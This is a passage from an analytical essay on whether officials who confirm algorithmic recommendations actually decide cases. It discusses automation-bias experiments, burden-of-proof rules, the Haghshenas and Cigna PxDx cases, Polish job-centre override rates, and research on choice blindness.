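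This is in some ways better evidence of deciding than the Dane County trial. A low agreement rate could come from officials who overrule a system at random or because they dislike it. It is much harder to explain why workers would overrule a score more often when it was wrong, unless they were responding to something about the family. The main limitation is that most of the scoring errors were small.

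The benefits office differs because the quick officer looks only at the score, so could not notice that a missing record had turned into a zero.

People can also be selective about which advice they accept. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested this with predictions about teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. They found no automatic deference in either of two experiments, and people treated an algorithm's advice much like a human expert's. In the second experiment, however, participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This result comes from one experiment and may not hold for officials at work. If it does hold, officials are making discriminatory decisions, and their overrides would still make them look independent.

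### Asking for a view first

Researchers can learn more directly what a person thinks by asking before they reveal the recommendation. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers categorised an image, then saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 85% of the time, and could then adopt it. If a worker's first answer matched the AI's, the researchers knew the worker hadn't got it from the AI. Asking first solves the problem with the first two rows in the table of possibilities, where the log records only agreement.

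Some experiments that record people's judgments before and after they see advice find little influence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite one on bail, by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, in which people changed their predictions after algorithmic advice in only 7% of cases. That is a share of all cases, so people presumably changed their predictions more often when the advice disagreed with them. The influence was still much smaller than with the CVs, where participants saw the recommendations while they were choosing. Making a prediction before seeing the advice may explain part of the difference, but the tasks were also very different.

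Asking people for their own decision first probably changes what they do as well as revealing it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research which found that people are less likely to over-rely on AI if they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. This makes sense, because an officer who has already written "grant" will notice when the system disagrees.

The opposite danger is that people stick to a first answer because they have committed to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes hiding a language model's output until an accountant has recorded a conclusion, the main evidence for it and a confidence level from 0 to 100%. It leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance or entrench mistaken first views. Some people might also keep their own answer to avoid looking dependent on the AI. The workers in *Barriers to AI Adoption* knew that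 the experimenters were tracking whether they adopted its suggestions.

Recording a view before seeing the recommendation makes the biggest difference to whether anyone reached a conclusion about the case. An officer who reads the file and writes "grant, 70% confident" has reached one, which the quick officer never does. If the system then recommends "refuse" and the officer rereads the file and changes the result, they have decided the claim with the help of a second opinion. If they switch only because the system is usually right, their own conclusion about the claimant isn't the one that took effect.

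A hurried officer could defeat the arrangement by entering "refuse, 50%" for every claim just to see the recommendation. The office would then record these entries as independent judgements, even though the officer had not judged the claims.

An experiment in which officers give their own view first also can't show how much they defer in an office where the recommendation comes first. Measuring that requires some officers or claims to go without a recommendation, for comparison. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment software, suggests comparing at least four arrangements: people alone, people with an AI prediction, people with a prediction and the evidence for it, and a system that can pass a case to a person or ask for more information.

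### Green's argument and the evidence of discretion

If people often follow wrong advice, laws that rely on human reviewers may be giving the public false reassurance. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents, 23 of them laws or bills, and argued roughly as follows:

1. Governments rely on human oversight to make it acceptable to use algorithms in serious decisions.
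2. Most research suggests that people can't reliably do the overseeing that these policies require.
3. Oversight that doesn't work gives governments false confidence in faulty algorithms, and lets agencies and suppliers shift the blame for harm onto front-line staff.

Therefore, governments should stop treating individual reviewers as the main safeguard.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the evidence from courts should calm fears about automation bias, which seems to contradict premise 2. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable. A judge at a public hearing is in a very different position from someone paid $8.65 to screen CVs online.

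Much of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish deciding from catching errors. Green is concerned with quality control, so by that standard a reviewer who overrules correct recommendations has failed. The judges in Dane County overruled many recommendations without becoming more accurate, which is consistent with both Green's premise and the claim that judges use real discretion. Their rulings could satisfy a law that requires a human decision, but would not achieve the aim of a law that relies on people to correct the algorithm.

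Green has more trouble explaining the child-welfare workers, because they did respond to errors. Some judges did too. In a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, a minority overrode a risk score and did better than the score would have. They seem to have made good use of facts such as aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse than the score were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which do little to predict whether someone will misbehave before trial.

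Green could reply that a safeguard has to be reliable, and that a minority of skilful judges isn't enough. That is a fair objection to a policy that adds a human reviewer to any system and assumes the reviewer will catch its mistakes. It is less convincing against a policy that gives reviewers independent information and time to use it, then checks whether their overrides improve the results. The remaining disagreement is largely about how often agencies will take all these steps.

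None of these experiments tests premise 3, which is about how institutions behave. That premise could be true even when reviewers use real discretion, since an agency can blame a judge who thought hard about a case as easily as one who didn't.

Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm for serious decisions, an agency should have to justify it in writing and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without democratic approval.

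A benefits authority could gather some of that evidence in a pilot by hiding the recommendation on a random sample of claims. But it would also have to compare its officers with the software alone. In clinical data analysed in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, clinicians with AI help did better than clinicians without it, but not better than the model alone. If the pilot produced the same result, the authority could show that the software helped its officers, but not that officers using it were more accurate than the software alone. If it still wanted officers to decide the claims, it would have to justify that on grounds of accountability or claimants' wish to have a person consider their case.

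## Proving that a decision was consciously made

Experiments show how officers tend to treat recommendations across many cases, but a claimant usually wants to know whether the officer who pressed Confirm on their refusal thought about their claim. Nobody else could see what the officer was thinking, the authority holds whatever records exist, and the dispute may start months later. Often neither side can prove much, so the result depends on which side has the burden of proof.

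### Who has to prove it

Suppose the benefits office kept no record of how an officer handled a claim. The claimant says nobody considered it, and the office says the officer did.

Under the GDPR, the missing record is mainly the authority's problem. Article 5(2) requires an organisation to follow the Regulation's basic principles, including lawfulness, and to be able to demonstrate that it does. If the authority says Article 22 doesn't apply because an officer was meaningfully involved, it should have evidence of that involvement.

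In the 2023 Amsterdam appeal, Uber lacked evidence that its staff had consciously decided to deactivate drivers' accounts. Uber said a risk team in Kraków had manually investigated every suspected fraud. According to *April 2023*, WageIndicator's summary of the ruling, the court had no examples or figures of cases in which the team had spoken to a blocked driver before deciding whether to deactivate the account permanently. The drivers didn't have to prove that the team had done nothing.

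Someone who asks a court to review a government decision usually starts from a weaker position. Under the "presumption of regularity", American courts presume that an agency's statements about its process are accurate, but not that its decision was reasonable or lawful (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, 2025). If the authority says that an officer considered the claim, an American court would start by believing it. An authority with no records could therefore lose under data protection law but win under the presumption, on the same facts.

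The presumption makes sense if officials normally read the files, since courts would otherwise spend much of their time checking that they had. It makes less sense in an office where software proposes every result and officials typically confirm it within seconds.

Just Security's *U.S. Supreme Court's Rejection of the "Presumption of Regularity"* reports that many federal judges now think the Trump administration has forfeited the presumption of regularity through its own conduct. In *Trump v. Cook*, a case about removing a Federal Reserve governor, Chief Justice Roberts repeated an earlier remark that judges need not show "a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free".

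These disputes are about pretexts, where an official acts for one reason and gives another. The quick officer may not be hiding a reason, and the habitual officer may not have one. But judges don't have to be naive, and they could presumably also conclude that an officer who spent five seconds on a forty-page file didn't read it.

### Asking the Secretary

The most direct way to find out whether an official considered a case is to ask the official, but *United States v. Morgan* (1941) made this difficult in the United States. In that dispute over stockyard fees, the trial court let the market agencies question the Secretary of Agriculture about how he had reached his conclusions, how much of the record he had studied and what he had discussed with his staff. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was improper, because courts and administrators should respect each other's independence, and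 judges are not questioned about how carefully they read the papers.

This is in tension with the 1936 ruling, which made an order invalid if the Secretary signed it without considering the evidence. The agencies were still entitled to have him consider the evidence, but they had lost the obvious way to check whether he had.

Courts normally judge an agency's action on its stated reasons and the record behind them, but they may allow further evidence after a strong showing of "bad faith or improper behavior", according to Just Security. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court said that if officials made no formal findings at the time, questioning them may be the only way to review what they did.

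An officer who refuses a claim without giving reasons is therefore easier to question than one who attaches a standard paragraph. This gives the authority an incentive to attach standard paragraphs, whether or not anyone has thought about them.

It is less clear whether *Morgan* also protects computer logs. The authority could argue that a log of how long the file was open reveals the extent of the officer's study, which the agencies in *Morgan* weren't allowed to ask about. The claimant could reply that reading a timestamp doesn't require questioning anyone. The claimant's argument seems stronger, because much of the concern in *Morgan* was about making officials testify.

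### The visa officer in Ankara

Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian citizen, applied for a permit to start a lift and escalator business in Canada. An officer at the Canadian embassy in Ankara refused it in March 2022. Haghshenas argued, among other things, that the decision came from artificial intelligence in the form of Chinook, software that Canadian immigration staff use to process applications.

In the Federal Court of Canada's *Majid Haghshenas v. The Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023), Justice Brown rejected that argument. The evidence was that a visa officer had made the decision, with "input assembled by artificial intelligence". The issue was whether the decision was reasonable on the record, and Brown wrote that to hold otherwise "would elevate process over substance". Brown also relied on earlier rulings that a court presumes an officer has reviewed all the evidence unless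 someone shows otherwise, and that the challenger must show the decision is unreasonable.

Haghshenas may have been wrong about the software. *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024), published by the immigration department, IRCC, describes Chinook as an Excel-based tool that doesn't use AI. It displays information from the department's main system in a more convenient form. The International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* reports that the department also says Chinook doesn't recommend decisions. If so, the officer in Ankara wasn't shown a recommendation like "refuse, risk 87 of 100", and the case is a poor guide to how a Canadian court would treat an officer who was.

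Justice Brown's reasoning would still apply to that officer, because under it the use of software is irrelevant if the result is reasonable. This view has some merit, since a claimant who plainly fails a condition of the benefit gains little from a second refusal by someone who spends more time on the claim.

But the argument is weakened by the court's refusal to weigh the evidence again. Brown stressed that a reviewing court does this only in unusual circumstances, because weighing the evidence is the officer's job. One justification for this deference is that the first decision-maker is better placed to judge the facts. If the officer only confirmed a recommendation, neither the officer nor the court has weighed the evidence, and the court is deferring to a judgement that no person made.

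The presumption requires applicants to show the contrary, which they would also struggle to do. In an earlier case, *Ocran*, the immigration department had not kept the Chinook spreadsheets, so they weren't in the court's record. According to CILA, an association of Canadian immigration lawyers, the court left open whether this made the record deficient. Under a 2024 ruling, *Mehrara*, applicants are entitled to know "not much at all" about the software, according to Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

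### A hundred hours for 300,000 claims

People find the time spent on a decision the most persuasive evidence, as with the lawyer who had Bock's complaint open for four seconds. The most striking figures come from the American health insurer Cigna. Its PxDx system checks each claim against a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for the diagnosis. If they don't match, the system flags the claim for denial and sends it to a Cigna doctor.

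ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Former employees said the doctors signed off denials in batches without seeing patient records. One said it took ten seconds to sign off fifty.

Cigna called it "incorrect" to say that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and said it built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also disputed other parts of the reporting and, in a statement ProPublica published later, complained of "many mischaracterizations".

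An average of 1.2 seconds per claim doesn't show how long a doctor spent on any particular claim. If a doctor approves fifty claims at once, the average is the time for the batch divided by fifty. The same average could also result if a doctor studied one claim for an hour and approved thousands of others with little or no review.

One Cigna doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of the year. Two months of full-time work is roughly 320 hours, so even if this doctor had done nothing else, each claim would have had less than ten seconds. Spending five minutes on each would have taken about five years. Even if Cigna's data on the average time were wrong, the number of claims alone would show that the doctor can't have read most of the files.

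Whether that matters depends on what the doctor had to decide. If the only question was whether the diagnosis appeared on a list, a program could answer it and a doctor's review would add nothing. But Cigna told one patient, Nick van Terheyden, that a $350 blood test was not "medically necessary", which sounds like a judgement about his case. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his records and found that it had been necessary.

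Somebody at Cigna did think about denials of this kind, but as a group rather than individually. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the list. An internal presentation estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million. Cigna added the test, although the presentation acknowledged that doing so would "create a negative customer experience".

That presentation is better evidence of a conscious decision than anything in a doctor's log, because it predates the decision and sets out the alternatives and the cost of each. It suggests that Cigna consciously decided to deny a class of claims, while the signatures on the letters implied that a doctor had decided each patient's claim individually.

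In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, filed in California in July 2023, patients allege that the company broke a state requirement to examine claims individually. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the judge found that three of them, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, had no standing to complain about Cigna's PxDx system. Cigna had submitted an affidavit from one of its doctors. Patients can't tell from a denial letter which system produced it, so the company's evidence can settle even the preliminary question of whether PxDx was used.

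The remaining plaintiffs have since had much better access to evidence. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages by August 2026, and lawyers had begun questioning its witnesses. The parties proposed that the plaintiffs file their request for a class action by 29 October, with further arguments continuing until March 2027. The trial date was 30 November 2027. A similar case, *Snyder*, is under way in Connecticut. The 1.2-second figure remains a journalists' finding from internal documents, and no court has ruled on whether Cigna's doctors reviewed claims properly.

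### When staff change one result in 170

If officers almost never override the system, the authority may say that the system is almost always right, while a critic may say that the officers aren't checking its recommendations. The override rate is consistent with both explanations.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* describes a profiling tool that Polish job centres used from 2014 to 2019 to measure employability and allocate help. The tool scored people on 24 questions and placed them in one of three profiles. About a third landed in the lowest profile, which gave them access to hardly any help. Counsellors could change the result, and *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by the same researchers, reports that they did so in 0.58% of cases, or about one in 170. For a counsellor with the average caseload of 234 people, that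 is one or two changes.

Suppose that staff override whenever they consider a case and disagree with the recommendation, and never otherwise. Suppose also that the cases they consider are typical, and that independent reviewers would disagree with the system as often as staff would if they considered every case. Then:

share of cases considered = override rate ÷ share of recommendations that reviewers would reject

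At the Polish rate, rounded up to 0.6%, staff would override six of 1,000 recommendations. If reviewers would reject 80 of the 1,000, staff found only six of those 80, or 7.5%, which suggests that they considered about 75 of the 1,000 cases. If reviewers would reject only the six that staff overrode, the same override rate is consistent with staff having considered every case.

| Recommendations reviewers would reject, of 1,000 | Staff overrides | Share of cases considered |
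|---|---|---|
| 80 | 6 | 7.5% |
| 40 | 6 | 15% |
| 20 | 6 | 30% |
| 6 | 6 | 100% |

You can therefore learn almost nothing from an override rate about whether staff considered cases until you know how often careful reviewers would disagree with the recommendations. Those reviewers must not see the recommendation or the officer's result. In the CV experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people's choices closely followed biased recommendations, and reviewers could be influenced in the same way. If reviewers disagreed with 80 recommendations when working blind but only ten when they could see them, using the second figure would make it look as though staff considered 60% of cases.

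A blind review needn't be large. In a random sample of 500 claims, reviewers would reject about 40 recommendations if the true rate were 8%, and about three if it were 0.6%. At twenty minutes a claim, that is roughly four weeks' work for one officer. Having two reviewers for each claim and counting only the recommendations that both reject would be better, because an officer could consider a close claim carefully and reasonably agree with the system.

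Poland also shows how the assumptions can fail. Counsellors who changed a profile had to type a justification, and the software warned them that it registered every change. Some of them probably disagreed with a profile but left it unchanged. If they changed only one in four of the profiles they disagreed with, the 7.5% would become 30%. The estimate can also be too high. If officers open only the files that look odd, they may disagree with 40% of what they read, and six overrides in 1,000 cases would then mean that they had considered only 15.

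Polish counsellors could also influence the result without overriding the tool, because they entered most of the answers it scored. The list of obstacles to finding work didn't include homelessness, so one counsellor would choose "too much competition" or "lack of job-seeking skills" for a homeless person. Some made sure that such a person ended up in the lowest profile, whatever the score. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) describes staff who worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. A counsellor who picks answers to get the profile they want has decided the case, even though the log records agreement with the computer.

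Other counsellors seem to have decided very little. In *Profiling the unemployed*, Niklas reports that many clerks treated the computer as the final decision-maker, although the government had designed the tool to be advisory. Interviews averaged 5.2 minutes in December 2014, and 69% lasted no more than four minutes the following year. The software filled in eight of the 24 answers automatically, leaving an average of at most 15 seconds for each of the others in those shorter interviews. Still, 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, which means they had disagreed with it and acted on that disagreement.

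### From the average to one claimant

Suppose a blind review shows that the benefits office's staff consider 7.5% of cases. A claimant whose refusal they confirmed can estimate the chance that somebody considered the claim. Of 1,000 cases, staff considered 75 and overrode six of those. They confirmed the other 994, of which they had considered 69, or about 7%. Does so low a chance prove that nobody considered this claim?

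The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen raised a similar problem in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 paid. If the organiser sues one spectator at random, it is more likely than not that this person got in without paying, yet hardly anyone thinks the organiser should win. The probability is based only on how many people watched and how many paid, with no evidence about this spectator. The claimant's 93% is much higher than the organiser's 50.1%, but it has the same defect.

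The burden of proof matters most here. If the claimant must prove that nobody considered the claim, a court may want more specific evidence than an average. If the authority must prove that somebody did consider it, the average counts heavily against the authority, which is also the party that can look for evidence about this claim.

That evidence would normally be a log, and the ICO advises organisations to keep a record of how a person was involved. A log is better evidence that an officer did not consider a claim than that they did. If nobody at the office ever opened the file, nobody weighed its contents, but an officer who had it open for twenty minutes may not have been reading it. A log also has to cover any earlier visits to the file, not just the final screen.

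Officers who know that managers measure reading time can leave files open while they do something else. An office could instead test attention by adding invented claims to the queue, as airports show security staff fictional images of weapons in luggage. If the system recommends refusing an invented claimant for being under the minimum age, and the file gives an age of 52, an officer who reads the file will notice the error. An officer who confirms 46 of 50 such refusals isn't reading. The results would be strong evidence of how the officer works but, like the average, wouldn't settle what happened to a particular real claim.

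### Asking the officer

In countries where lawyers may question the officer, the officer will probably say, "Yes, I considered it." The officer could be lying, but psychologists have found that people can also sincerely give false accounts of their own choices.

In *Telling more than we can know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed the evidence and argued that people often can't observe the process behind a judgement. They report a plausible cause instead, much as an outsider would guess one. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when the researchers suggested it.

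In an experiment published in *Science* in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials the researcher used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. In the rest, they defended a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by praising features that only the substituted face had, such as earrings. The researchers called this choice blindness.

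If people can explain a choice they never made, a fluent explanation from the quick officer is weak evidence that the officer reached a conclusion about the claimant. The officer can look at the file before the hearing, see that the claimant had missed two appointments, and honestly come to remember this as the reason.

One reply is that both experiments used choices that hardly mattered. The stockings were the same, and nothing depended on which face a person preferred. An officer who spent half an hour on a difficult claim would surely notice if someone handed back the opposite result. That is a fair point, but it helps the careful officer more than the quick one, who has little to remember. In a 2012 study by Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg, many people also argued for the reverse of moral opinions they had just marked on a questionnaire.

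Another reply is that the accuracy of a report depends on when it is made. K. Anders Ericsson and the organisation theorist Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people report their thoughts fairly accurately while they are having them, but less accurately when they reconstruct them later or explain causes they never attended to. A note that the officer writes while reading the file is therefore better evidence than testimony a year later.

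The way people are questioned can also affect how well they recall a decision. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment in 2013 and had a trained interviewer help some participants recall in detail how they had chosen. With that help, participants noticed 80% of the swaps, compared with about a third without it. But few lawyers question people this way, and an officer who has confirmed ninety claims in a morning may have nothing to recall about any one of them.

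Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know many private facts, including what they were paying attention to. So it is more useful to ask the officer "Did you open the doctor's letter?" than "Why did you refuse?", especially if a log can confirm the answer. An officer's admission of not doing part of the job also deserves more weight than an assurance of having done it, since people rarely invent such failures. But it still matters whom the admission helps. The tax official who admitted not reading the letter to Pintarich, for example, gave evidence that let the tax office keep its claim for interest.

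### Reasons that software can write

Many authorities must give reasons for a refusal. Until recently, those reasons were often quite good evidence that someone had thought about the case.

The only reason given in Haghshenas's refusal letter was that the officer wasn't satisfied he would leave Canada, "based on the purpose of your visit", which could apply to thousands of applicants. In the notes, however, the officer pointed out that the proposed salary for an engineer was below the provincial average, that the business plan forecast profits of over $540,000 in the first year without evidence of any clients, and that it budgeted for an office but not for a warehouse. Nobody could have written those notes without going through the business plan.

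A specific reason can still be a bad one. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records did not show a previously documented vitamin D deficiency. Unlike the first letter, this explanation suggests that somebody looked at the records. But it is a poor reason for refusing to pay for the test, because his own doctor had found the deficiency through that test.

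A duty to give reasons may cause thinking as well as record it. Judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they reached a result, tried to justify it and found that they couldn't. An officer who has to explain why a claimant fails a condition might likewise discover that the claimant meets it. For this to work, the duty has to apply when officers agree with the recommendation as well as when they override it. In Poland, counsellors had to justify a profile only if they changed it, so agreeing with the computer took less work than thinking about whether it was right.

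When software drafts the reasons for a decision, specific details show that the software processed the file, but not that a person did. A language model could read Haghshenas's business plan and produce notes about the engineer's salary and the missing warehouse in a few seconds. If the benefits system drafts reasons this way for every refusal, the quick officer's letters will be as detailed as the careful officer's.

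An officer who reads a draft, checks it against the file and agrees with it has decided the claim, even if someone else wrote the draft. Officials have always signed other people's drafts. The Secretary of Agriculture accepted most of the 180 findings that his staff had proposed, and a minister's letter is still the minister's when a civil servant wrote it. But the draft would look the same if the officer had not checked it, so the evidence that the officer made a decision has to come from the checking.

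The officer's edits raise the same problem as overrides. An officer who changes 1% of drafts may be careless or may have an excellent drafting tool, and again the authority could find out which only through a blind review. The authority could also have the officer write a sentence before the draft appears, stating the fact that settles the claim. "Savings of 17,200, limit 16,000, no exception applies" takes half a minute to type. The officer has to find the figures to write it, unless the screen with the recommendation already displays them.

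Software-drafted reasons are still useful to the claimant. If a letter lists savings of 17,200, the claimant can dispute that figure with a bank statement, whether or not an officer ever considered it. This may be all they need for an appeal that reconsiders the whole claim. It is not enough where the law requires a person to consider the claim, or where a court will defer to the officer's assessment of the evidence. In those cases a detailed letter could do harm, because well-written reasons make it harder for the claimant to persuade anyone that the officer never opened the file.
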